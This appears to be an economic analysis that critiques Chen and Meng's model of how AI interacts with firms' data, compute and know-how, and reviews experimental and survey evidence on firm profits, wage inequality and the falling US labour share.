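Hiring accounts for much of the difference. If both firms had the same workforce, the one with ten times the assets would produce only 1.4 times as much before AI and 2.1 times as much afterwards. But more assets make each worker more productive, so the larger firm hires more people, which increases its lead.

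Profit in this model means revenue minus wages, so it includes the cost of financing and maintaining the firm's assets. AI widens the gap in total profits, but the larger firm still doesn't earn a higher rate of return than the smaller one. It earns about half as much per unit of K after AI, up from about a fifth before.

The figure of 5.2 also doesn't follow from the two-part production function that Chen and Meng use to justify a rising η. Labour appears only in the traditional part of that function, so more AI output doesn't lead a firm to hire anyone. The profit exponent then always lies between 0.32, the figure for traditional production, and ψ. With ψ at 0.5 it can never reach 0.72. Keeping the labour exponent at 0.55 and starting from a smaller firm with equal amounts of both kinds of output, the results are:

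| Production function | Profit of a firm with ten times the assets |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.1 times |
| After AI, simple function with η = 0.323 | 5.2 times |
| After AI, two-part function with ψ = 0.5 | 2.8 times |
| After AI, two-part function with ψ = 0.25 | 1.9 times |

In the last row, AI narrows the gap in profits even though ψ is larger than η₀. The gap widens only if ψ exceeds 0.32, not just 0.142, so Chen and Meng's test for whether AI concentrates profits is too easy to pass.

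### Can the gap feed itself?

Chen and Meng also consider whether concentration could become self-reinforcing. In their model, firms reinvest a fixed share of profits in more K. The assets of large firms grow faster in percentage terms than those of small firms only if profit rises more than proportionally with K, which means:

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma_L} > 1$$

They estimate 0.72, so they don't think this is happening now, but they call it plausible within 10 to 20 years. It can't happen in their model as written, because the condition is equivalent to η + γ_L > 1 and they assume that η + γ_L is below one.

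One of their two routes to self-reinforcement also has the opposite effect. They write that γ_L could fall as AI replaces workers, "reducing the denominator", but the denominator is 1−γ_L, which rises when γ_L falls. The ratio therefore falls, because a firm that needs fewer workers gets less of a boost from hiring. If γ_L went from 0.55 to 0.45 and η stayed at 0.323, the ratio would fall from 0.72 to 0.59.

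Their own example has the same problem. It raises η to 0.40 and lowers γ_L from 0.55 to 0.45, which gives a ratio of 0.73. If γ_L had not changed, the ratio would have been 0.89. The rise in η moves the economy towards self-reinforcement, but the fall in γ_L undoes most of that movement.

With a ratio below one, small firms catch up with large ones in the model. Suppose reinvested profits add 10 per cent a year to a small firm's assets. A firm with ten times the assets has 5.2 times the profits, so reinvestment adds only 5.2 per cent to its assets. If assets lose 5 per cent of their value each year, the small firm grows by 5 per cent and the large one by 0.2 per cent. Chen and Meng mention data feedback loops, the benefits of scaling up compute and markets where the best product wins most of the customers. Any of these might keep large firms ahead, but the model's equations don't include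 them separately.

### One index for three assets

The model combines data, compute and organisational capital into a single quantity, K. Chen and Meng acknowledge this limitation and say a richer model would treat each asset separately. Separating them matters because AI could raise the value of one asset while lowering that of another. For example, better AI might make an insurer's claims records more useful and its old software routines worthless.

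The single index also doesn't account for firms renting compute. Suppose compute accounts for 0.1 of the elasticity of 0.323 and any firm can rent as much as it wants at the market price. Compute then works like labour in the model, and a firm with more data and know-how rents more compute. The profit exponent for the other two assets becomes 0.223/(1 − 0.55 − 0.1), or about 0.64, and a firm with ten times as much of them earns 4.3 times the profit instead of 5.2. If chips are sold out, firms that have already secured them keep a separate advantage.

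Because K is a single number, it also can't show how well a firm's assets work together. An insurer with excellent records but nobody who can use them might have the same K as one with average records and skilled staff. The bottleneck argument suggests that the second insurer would gain much more from better AI.

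## Do firms that hold more of these assets gain more from AI?

An insurer with good records and skilled staff may earn more than its competitors after it adopts AI, but it probably earned more before. To find out whether its records make AI more valuable, a researcher would ideally compare four groups of insurers: those with good or poor records, each with and without AI. Suppose insurers with poor records settle 100 claims a day without AI and 110 with it, while those with good records settle 120 and 150. The test for complementarity is whether AI adds more in the second case:

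$$(150 - 120) - (110 - 100) = 20 > 0$$

If AI added 10 claims a day in both cases, the insurers with good records would still be ahead, but AI wouldn't have widened the gap. Neither of the two most relevant experiments varied both access to AI and the assets firms hold. One gave AI to some businesses and not others, and the other taught some businesses how to use AI they already had.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

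In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly gave about half an AI adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls.

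The researchers combined revenue and profit into one index, which they measured in three surveys before the experiment and four afterwards. As planned in advance, they also compared owners whose businesses had done better than the median before the experiment with those whose businesses had done worse.

| Group | Effect of the AI adviser, in standard deviations | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
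| All entrepreneurs | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between high and low | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

Low performers' revenue and profit fell by nearly 10 per cent while high performers' rose by about 15 per cent, so the average effect was close to zero. A high performer that had earned three times as much as a low performer would now earn about 3.8 times as much (3 × 1.15 / 0.9).

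The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, also with a p-value of 0.02.

The 2024 draft of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* suggested that the result arose because low performers had asked for help with harder problems. The published version concludes that the result depended on which advice the owners followed, and that the two groups' questions and the AI's answers don't explain it. For example, following general advice to cut prices could hurt a business, while renting out new gaming accessories could help the right shop.

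This looks like complementarity between AI and good judgement, a form of know-how. But the researchers randomised only access to the AI. High performers may also have had more savings, better locations or more loyal customers, any of which could have helped them act on the advice. Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the difference, since owners who already used ChatGPT every week showed no detectable difference in their response. Newer models may give bad advice less often than GPT-4 did in 2023, which would help low performers most.

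### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) varied know-how directly among 515 fast-growing start-ups. All received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to pay for using them. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

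The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI and completed 12 per cent more tasks than the other group. They were also 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 per cent lower, while their demand for labour didn't change. This is the best evidence so far that organisational know-how helps a firm gain from AI, because the start-ups were assigned to the two groups at random.

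It still isn't a full test, because every group that saw the case studies also had AI, and some of the lessons might have helped the firms without it. The average is also a poor guide to how a typical start-up did, because the gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one company went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. A few results like that can greatly raise the average when most firms earn very little.

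The know-how in this experiment was also easy to share. If a firm can learn where to use AI from case studies, its competitors can too, and the firm that worked it out first won't earn a rent from it for long. The large gains among the top start-ups suggest that they also had something the programme couldn't teach, such as a better product or more capable founders.

### Seven experiments in one company

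*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments in 2023 and 2024 at a large online retail platform, which connects hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. Adding a chatbot to answer buyers' questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3 per cent. Better search and product descriptions raised sales by about 2 to 3 per cent, while at least one use in advertising had no detectable effect.

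The chatbot may have helped so much because shoppers in the comparison group had no live help before buying. If so, AI made up for something the company lacked, which is nearly the opposite of complementing something it had. New and infrequent shoppers also gained more than experienced ones. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but those estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

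Fixed costs still favour large sellers. The successful uses of AI added about $5 in sales per shopper each year. That could easily cover the cost of building the tools on a platform with millions of shoppers, but perhaps not at a small shop. By 2025 the platform had more than 60 uses for AI. One of the researchers worked for the company and two others consulted for it.

### US factories' early losses

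Evidence about start-ups and online shops may not apply to an insurer with thousands of staff and decades-old systems. The most detailed study of established firms is McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factory managers about their use of AI in 2021, and compared the results of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The study covers AI from before generative AI, used for tasks such as checking products for defects and forecasting sales.

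The researchers combined managers' answers into an index of AI use. Factories one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity (output relative to labour, equipment and other inputs) than otherwise similar factories. The true loss could be larger, because well-run factories may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI's effect on productivity look better than it is.

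To deal with this, McElheran and colleagues looked for something that affected AI use but not productivity directly, and chose whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. This gave a much larger loss, about 44 per cent, but the estimate applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having that expertise.

The 44 per cent figure deserves a lot of caution. Factories that didn't report the barrier used AI only about 8 per cent more than those that did. The method therefore scales up a small difference in productivity between the two groups, including any part unrelated to AI. For example, managers who had never considered AI might not have reported a lack of expertise.

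On average, early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. This fits the J-curve, but mismeasurement explains only part of the early losses. Factories that used AI also built up more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

Older factories accounted for much of the loss. Many had given up management practices that had made them productive, such as setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of these practices explains about half of the fall in older factories' productivity. Young factories had fewer useful routines to disrupt, so organisational capital built for an older way of working may have been a disadvantage. Chen and Meng's single index of assets can't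 represent this, because in their model having more of an asset always helps.

Factories with some kinds of existing know-how were more likely to use AI, namely those that closely tracked their production or already used cloud computing or statistical forecasting. Like Bresnahan and colleagues' evidence on computers, this may only show that well-run factories adopt many new things.

Companies with several factories may have had another advantage. Factories that didn't use AI had about 40 per cent higher labour productivity if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. Such a company could try AI in one factory and apply the lessons in the others, while a company with one factory has to bear all the disruption in that factory. But the 40 per cent figure comes from the same general method as the 44 per cent loss, so its size is also doubtful.

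### Which firms gain most?

An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Tania Babina and co-authors, 2024), found that listed American companies that invested more in AI grew faster, mainly through new products. The growth was concentrated among larger firms. This study also predates generative AI, and companies that were already successful may have had more money to invest. McElheran and colleagues suggest that their results are less favourable partly because their sample includes many smaller firms without the advantages of large listed companies.

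*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. It estimates each European firm's exposure to AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms, because the European firm's own success is unlikely to have affected those rates. It finds that AI adoption raised European firms' labour productivity by 4 per cent. According to OODA Loop's summary of the research, *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe*, the benefits went disproportionately to medium and large firms and to those that invested in intangible assets.

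The European result is stronger evidence of complementarity than a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would be. It could still be misleading if American firms adopted AI fastest in industries where productivity was rising everywhere for other reasons. Firms also choose how much to invest in intangible assets, so the ones that invested most may have been better managed in other ways.

Singapore's trade ministry (MTI) found a different result for small firms. Its study, *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI by 2024. Revenue and employment rose at these firms, and the revenue gains were larger for very small and medium-sized firms. CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, similarly reports that AI's effect on sales tapers off among very large firms.

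These findings may not conflict, because the European study measures productivity while the other two measure revenue or sales. Even on the same measure, a small firm can gain more in percentage terms while falling further behind in absolute terms. If AI raises revenue by 10 per cent at a firm with revenue of $1 million and by 3 per cent at one with revenue of $1 billion, the gains are $100,000 and $30 million.

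### What executives expect

In late 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 senior US finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The survey is more recent than most studies of firms' results, but it relies on what executives reported and expected.

| | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Median planned spending on AI in 2026 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
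| Median planned spending per employee | $357 | $258 |
| Share of spending on subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |
| Median expected gain in productivity from AI in 2026 | 1.62% | 2.41% |

The researchers calculated the productivity gain by subtracting AI's expected effect on employment from its expected effect on revenue. Large firms expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7 per cent, while small firms expected a slight increase. This difference is almost as big as the 0.79 percentage point gap in their expected productivity gains. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that large firms expect larger productivity gains mostly because they expect to employ fewer people, with little difference in revenue growth.

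In a survey, firms that invested in AI reported larger productivity gains than those that didn't, but spending more made only a modest difference. This is some evidence that firms can benefit without investing heavily. However, spending on AI isn't the same as holding data or know-how. The survey can't show whether a firm with excellent records gets much more from a cheap subscription than a competitor does.

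The executives may also have been too optimistic. They estimated a larger effect of AI on productivity than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects benefits that take time to show up in revenue. Another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found only modest effects on productivity over the previous three years, according to AI News (2026).

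### Small firms are catching up in adoption

Large firms were generally the first to use AI. In the Singapore study, larger firms were more likely to use it even after accounting for industry and age, and McElheran and colleagues describe the same pattern across several countries. In the US executive survey, AI was already widespread among large firms in 2025, while adoption among small firms was moderate but expected by those firms to grow sharply in 2026. Barr sees small businesses' rapid adoption as a strong sign that AI could help entrepreneurs.

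Subscriptions probably explain much of this growth, but a firm that uses a chatbot to write emails counts the same in adoption figures as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Small firms could therefore catch up in adoption but still gain less. CITP finds that firms with more research and skilled people are far more likely to employ AI specialists, so studies that identify AI users by whether they employ specialists may miss many small firms that just pay for a subscription.

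When the Census Bureau asked factory managers in 2021 what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43 per cent cited cost and 28 per cent said it was hard to find a use for it. Only 12 per cent cited a lack of expertise, and 9 per cent cited employees' attitudes. Executives in the later survey mentioned untrained staff, privacy and doubts about whether the technology was ready. The difficulty of finding uses is consistent with the start-up experiment, in which firms with the same tools did better after learning where to apply them.

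Neither study lists missing data among the main barriers. In the factory survey, 91 per cent of plants stored at least some information digitally, but the average extent of digitisation was only 64 per cent. Managers who haven't found a use for AI may not yet know whether their data is good enough, so poor records could become a bigger obstacle once firms try to use AI for more than writing emails.

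A British trial should provide better evidence on whether helping small firms adopt AI also makes them more successful. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, plans to measure participants' revenue, new products and employment. The programme runs until the end of 2026.

### Who makes a profit from AI?

Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. A firm that uses AI pays a developer or cloud company, which in turn pays for chips. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that a company's position in this supply chain largely determines how much of the value it keeps. On this view, a company may have high revenue per employee because it can charge high prices rather than because it produces more. The executive survey can't separate greater efficiency from higher prices either, because it measures productivity from revenue.

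Chip makers have the clearest profits, since more than half of Nvidia's revenue is net income. This is partly because Nvidia records revenue when it makes a sale, while a cloud company spreads the cost of the chips over several years. Nvidia's hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of its products in the quarter ending October 2026. Writing this off over six years would add only about $2.5 billion to their costs each quarter, or about $5 billion if they wrote it off over three years.

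Cloud companies' profits therefore depend heavily on how long chips stay useful. An H100 rented out all year at the March 2026 price brings in about $20,600. A $30,000 chip loses $5,000 to $10,000 in value a year, and the rent left after that loss has to cover the server, building, electricity and financing. The owner could make a good profit on those terms, but much less if rents fall or the chip is often idle.

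Rapid revenue growth at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of profit because they spend so much on computing power. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, and its revenue would have to exceed that before it could pay its staff. Much of what customers pay these developers therefore goes to cloud companies and chip makers. Google can keep more of the money because it designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and develops its own models.

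Among firms that use AI, the evidence for higher revenue is stronger than the evidence for higher profit. The Singapore study found no statistically significant increase in profit within four years of adoption, and US factories' profits initially fell. The Kenyan trial found no clear average gain in profit, and the gain for high performers is uncertain.

Competition could reduce these profits further. Fang and colleagues note that the long-run effect on sales will depend partly on whether the rest of the industry adopts AI. Some of the extra sales in their experiments may have come from other retailers. If those retailers add equally good chatbots, they may win the customers back, and every retailer will still have to pay for the AI.

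## Do the gains reach workers' pay?

Even when AI makes a firm more profitable, its workers may not be paid more. AI can make people who do the same job perform more alike, which should narrow the gaps in their pay. But it can also make some firms much more profitable than others, which widens pay gaps between firms if the more profitable ones share the profit with their staff. Chen and Meng estimate that the two effects together would raise the Gini coefficient for wages by 0.005, which is close to no change, but this figure depends heavily on their assumptions.

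### When AI narrows the gap between workers

The best-known evidence comes from a study of 5,179 customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which some agents had an AI assistant. Chen and Meng report that the least skilled fifth resolved about 35 per cent more problems with it, while the most skilled fifth gained almost nothing. *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents and passed their methods on to novices. The best agents therefore supplied much of the know-how in software that their employer could give to any new recruit.

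Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in an experiment where 444 people, some using ChatGPT, did professional writing tasks. The weaker writers improved most. Chen and Meng say the spread of quality fell by roughly 40 per cent. But in their published summary, Noy and Zhang report that the time people took fell by 40 per cent, so Chen and Meng may have confused the two.

Later studies of service work mostly agree. In one experiment, inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, suggests that AI can also disrupt the way top performers work. If so, AI would narrow the gap between workers partly by holding back the best ones.

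AI doesn't always help the weaker worker. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors studied management consultants using AI and found that it narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants on tasks it could do well. On a task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't. *Verified, not generated* offers an explanation that fits most of these results. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker workers lack or is reliably good at the task, but it does harm or widens gaps when users have to judge its advice for themselves, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did.

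People may be able to learn to judge AI's advice. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that, in an educational setting, training and some guidance reduced the differences between people using AI without lowering their average performance. But *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that the skill gap may widen when people choose whether to seek feedback from AI.

Many of these experiments used models now several generations old. Newer models are reliable at more tasks, so they should narrow gaps more often. They can also do some of those tasks without a worker, and experiments on people who keep their jobs can't measure the effect of that.

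### Performance and pay

Chen and Meng represent the narrowing effect by adding the same amount to everyone's output. For a task that AI can help with, their main estimate is:

$$\text{output with AI} = h + 0.526\,\bar{h}$$

Here h is what a worker produces alone and h̄ is the average. Suppose one claims handler settles 10 claims a day, another settles 30 and the average is 20. AI adds about 10.5 claims a day to each handler's output, so the first now settles about 20.5 and the second about 40.5. The better handler now settles about twice as many claims as the other, down from three times as many. If AI had instead doubled everyone's output, the ratio would still be three to one.

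The two handlers' pay may not change in the same way. In Chen and Meng's wage equation, workers receive the value of what AI adds to their output. It isn't obvious why an employer would pay this, since anyone it hired could get the same help from the software. If the employer keeps that value, the better handler could still earn three times as much as the other.

Chen and Meng also looked at actual pay in 635 US occupations in 2019 and 2023. The ratio of high earners' pay to low earners' pay within the same occupation fell by about 10 per cent on average. But when they compared similar kinds of work, the ratio didn't fall more in occupations more exposed to AI. This is a weak test, because few employers had adopted generative AI by May 2023, and the exposure measure shows what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone uses it.

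### How firms share profits with workers

Economists measure rent-sharing with an elasticity, which Chen and Meng call ξ. If ξ is 0.20, a firm with 10 per cent more profit pays its workers about 2 per cent more.

Workers who change employers provide a way to measure pay differences between firms. David Card, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline (2013) used records of such moves in West Germany to split wages into a part that goes with the worker and a part that depends on the employer:

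$$\log(\text{wage}) = \text{worker effect} + \text{firm effect} + \text{other factors}$$

They found that the firm effects became more unequal between 1985 and 2009. High-wage workers also became more likely to work for high-wage employers.

Jae Song and co-authors (2019) studied American earnings from 1978 to 2013 and found that about two-thirds of the rise in inequality was between firms and one-third was within them. They attributed the rise between firms to high earners increasingly working for high-paying firms and alongside other high earners, not to rich firms sharing more of their profits. After accounting for who worked where, they found no rise in the inequality of firms' own pay premiums.

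AI could widen pay gaps between firms in the same way, even if ξ were zero. If an insurer hires 50 highly paid AI engineers, its average pay rises even if its claims handlers get no raise. Li and colleagues see the movement of AI workers to leading firms as one way that technology could increase inequality between firms.

### Chen and Meng's calibration

Chen and Meng combine the two effects in one model. They choose values for five unknown parameters so that the model's results match six figures, most of them from earlier research. They repeat this 1,000 times, each time changing the six figures at random within their margins of error, to see how much the estimates vary.

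| Parameter | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution, relative to an average worker's output | 0.526 | 0.355 to 0.744 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 1.17 | 0.246 to 5.000 |
| Output elasticity of complementary assets before AI | 0.142 | 0.095 to 0.800 |
| Output elasticity of complementary assets after AI | 0.323 | 0.278 to 0.832 |
| Gini coefficient for complementary assets | 0.909 | 0.234 to 0.980 |

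The asset Gini of 0.909 is weak evidence about how unequally firms hold data, compute and know-how, because its interval covers almost the whole range from fairly equal holdings to near-total concentration.

Two of the six targets describe how AI changes performance: a 35 per cent fall in the spread of output on a task, and a halving of the gap between the top and bottom tenth of workers. The halving comes from an experiment with only 95 programmers. Another two describe firms. Differences within firms make up 30 per cent of wage inequality, and the four largest firms take 45 per cent of revenue in industries that use a lot of AI. The last two are a fall of 2.5 percentage points in the extra pay that education brings in routine office work, and a rise of 0.005 in the overall Gini coefficient.

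Chen and Meng take other values from earlier studies, including a ξ of 0.20. With these values, the wage Gini in the model rises by 0.005, with an interval from −0.015 to +0.026. The change is small because two large effects nearly offset each other. AI reduces the spread of pay among people in the same occupation by 21 per cent, but it also widens the pay gap between firms. A firm with ten times another's assets pays about 16 per cent more before AI and about 39 per cent more afterwards.

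The result changes sign when ξ is about 0.17:

| Rent-sharing elasticity (ξ) | Change in the wage Gini |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0143 |
| 0.07 | −0.0119 |
| 0.15 | −0.0033 |
| 0.18 | +0.0009 |
| 0.20 | +0.0050 |
| 0.25 | +0.0153 |

Chen and Meng give 0.07 to 0.25 as the realistic range for rent-sharing, or how much pay responds to profit, and cite Card, Heining and Kline's 2013 study as the source. But that study measured differences in pay between employers, not rent-sharing. In a later review with Ana Rute Cardoso, the same three economists put most estimates of rent-sharing between about 0.05 and 0.15. At any value in that range, wage inequality falls in Chen and Meng's model.

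Those estimates also usually relate pay to profit or value added per worker, while Chen and Meng apply ξ to a firm's total profit. In their model, the number of workers rises in proportion to profit, so a firm with 5.2 times the profit has 5.2 times the staff and the same profit per worker. If ξ applied to profit per worker instead, AI wouldn't widen pay gaps between firms, and the change in the wage Gini would be about −0.014, the same as with no rent-sharing.

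### Testing the result

The model's +0.005 is hardly a finding, because +0.005 is also one of the six targets the model was calibrated to match. Chen and Meng repeated the calibration without that target and got −0.009. They say the target comes from a US household survey and comparisons between industries. A household survey records changes in inequality from every cause, so it can't by itself show how much AI contributed. They give the target a margin of error of about 0.015, three times its size, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result.

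Another target seems to rest on a misreading. Song and co-authors found that one-third of the *rise* in inequality took place within firms. Chen and Meng use 30 per cent as the within-firm share of all wage inequality, but that share was more than half in the American data. Their model therefore probably starts with too much of its inequality between firms.

Chen and Meng also compare their estimate of 0.323 for the output elasticity after AI with two other studies. One found that firms adopting AI had higher revenue, which implies an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.19. The other found rising concentration in industries that use a lot of AI, which implies 0.32 to 0.33. Chen and Meng treat these as a single range that contains their estimate. But their result changes sign at about 0.29, so the first study's figures imply that wage inequality falls and the second's that it rises. The second study isn't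 independent evidence, because Chen and Meng also took their target for the largest firms' revenue share from it.

The paper includes a formula for the point at which the two effects balance, which makes it possible to check the boundary of 0.17. AI raises wage inequality if:

$$\xi^2\,V\,(p_1^2-p_0^2) > c^2 s\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^2}\right)$$

The left side is the increase in pay differences between firms. V is the variance of log K, where K is a firm's complementary assets, and p₀ and p₁ are the model's profit exponents before and after AI (0.316 and 0.718). The right side is the decrease in pay differences between workers. It depends on the spread of ability (c, which is 0.35), the share of tasks that AI can help with (s, 0.5) and AI's contribution (r, 0.526). This gives:

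$$0.35^2 \times 0.5 \times \left(1-\frac{1}{1.526^2}\right) \approx 0.035$$

The left side needs the variance of log K, which the paper doesn't state. If assets follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for things that a few firms hold in very large amounts, the variance follows from the Gini:

$$G = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_K}{\sqrt{2}}\right)-1$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_K is the standard deviation of log K. A Gini of 0.909 gives a σ_K of 2.39 and a variance of 5.71. The difference between the squared profit exponents is 0.718² − 0.316², or 0.416. The two sides are equal when:

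$$\xi = \sqrt{\frac{0.035}{5.71 \times 0.416}} \approx 0.12$$

Under the formula, the boundary is 0.12, not 0.17. At Chen and Meng's ξ of 0.20, the left side is 0.095, nearly three times the right side.

Part of the difference may come from how the model calculates the narrowing effect. Using the 21 per cent fall in the spread of pay from the main calibration raises the boundary to about 0.14. The formula also omits the tendency of able workers to join richer firms, which Chen and Meng expect AI to weaken, and including it would raise the boundary further. The boundary also depends on how assets are distributed. A lognormal distribution with a Gini of 0.77 would put it at 0.17, well within the interval for the estimate.

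Chen and Meng consider it certain that AI raises inequality more where assets are more concentrated, whatever the other values are. For example, they estimate a change of +0.022 for technology platforms and −0.026 for education and government. But their formula supports this result only if firms share some of their profit and AI makes complementary assets more productive. If cheap, widely available AI makes these assets less important, the formula gives greater concentration the opposite effect.

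### What a wage Gini leaves out

A larger problem is that the model measures only wage inequality. The wage Gini falls most when ξ is zero, meaning workers get none of their firm's extra profit. The owners get all of it, and the wage Gini doesn't include their income.

Suppose AI would raise an insurer's profit from A$20 million to A$30 million before any pay rises, and the insurer spends A$40 million a year on wages. If ξ is 0.20, pay rises by 8.4 per cent, so the staff get about A$3.4 million of the gain and the owners keep A$6.6 million. If ξ is 0.07, the staff get A$1.2 million and the owners keep A$8.8 million. In Chen and Meng's model, the second outcome counts as more equal because it creates a smaller pay gap between this insurer's staff and people at less profitable firms.

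Weak rent-sharing could therefore reduce wage inequality but make total income more unequal, depending on who owns the firms. The model can't capture this shift because it fixes wages at 55 per cent of a firm's revenue before any rent-sharing.

### The falling labour share

In the United States, workers' share of income has been falling. This labour share, which includes benefits as well as wages, was 52.8 per cent of non-farm business output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947, and a percentage point lower than in the last quarter of 2025.

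A measure for the whole economy shows a similar trend. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. The two measures cover different things, so the three-point difference between the second-quarter and third-quarter figures does not mean that labour's share fell by that much.

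Most of the long decline happened before generative AI. The business measure peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. He said in a November speech that it sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year (summarised in EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). Part of the decline comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for this.

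Barr's possible explanations are technology that replaces workers, the growing dominance of a few companies in many industries, and workers' weaker bargaining power. The growing dominance of a few companies can lower the labour share even if every company keeps paying its workers the same share of its income. Suppose two companies have equal incomes, and one pays 40 per cent of its income to workers while the other pays 70 per cent. Together they pay workers 55 per cent. If the first company grows until it has 70 per cent of their combined income, that figure drops to 49 per cent. AI could have this effect if it helps very profitable companies with relatively few staff grow faster than others.

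### How much of this is due to AI?

Rising prices seem to explain the fall in the labour share in the second quarter of 2026 better than AI does. The labour share equals labour costs per unit of output divided by the price of that output. Labour costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent, according to the first estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the share fell because prices rose faster. Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley found the same at non-financial companies, whose prices rose while their costs per unit barely changed. After inflation, hourly pay was 0.1 per cent lower than a year earlier.

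The third-quarter figures look more like what AI might cause. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent because productivity grew faster than pay. But one quarter is weak evidence, and many things besides AI can raise productivity. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains up to the second quarter largely to changes that came before the AI boom. In Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026), he says that labour's share of income could keep falling while profits go to a limited number of firms.

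AI suppliers' profits are now large enough to affect national figures for the labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers. Nvidia's net income in its latest quarter, annualised, would be $261 billion, or about 0.8 per cent of US GDP. Nvidia earns some of this abroad, so the effect on the American labour share must be smaller. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found AI development lowers the labour share across European regions.

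AI may also be holding down some workers' pay without eliminating their jobs. Economists at the investment firm Apollo compared pay in 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to measure exposure to AI. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, with no significant difference in employment. The effect was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for the highest-paid. If pay followed output, the experiments on performance would suggest the opposite pattern.

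Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result. The slowdown may also partly reflect the end of the rapid wage growth that low-paid workers saw just after the pandemic. The Apollo economists estimate that 5.8 million workers are missing out on about $28 billion a year, or roughly $4,800 each. In November, Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

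Research from IESE Business School, using data on 138 million workers, found that starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell most for junior staff and stayed flat or rose for senior staff, so the gap in starting pay between the two groups grew. These firms also hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level staff. Chen and Meng, by contrast, predict that pay gaps within firms will shrink. The finding and the prediction could both be true if AI narrows pay gaps among people doing the same job while making junior jobs less valuable.

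It is unclear whether AI has widened pay gaps between firms. Chen and Meng write that these gaps show "no sign of reversing", but they cite Song and co-authors, whose data end nine years before the release of ChatGPT. A proper test would follow the same workers as they move between employers and measure how much each employer uses AI. This would show whether firms that gain from AI pay their existing staff more or hire people who were already well paid.

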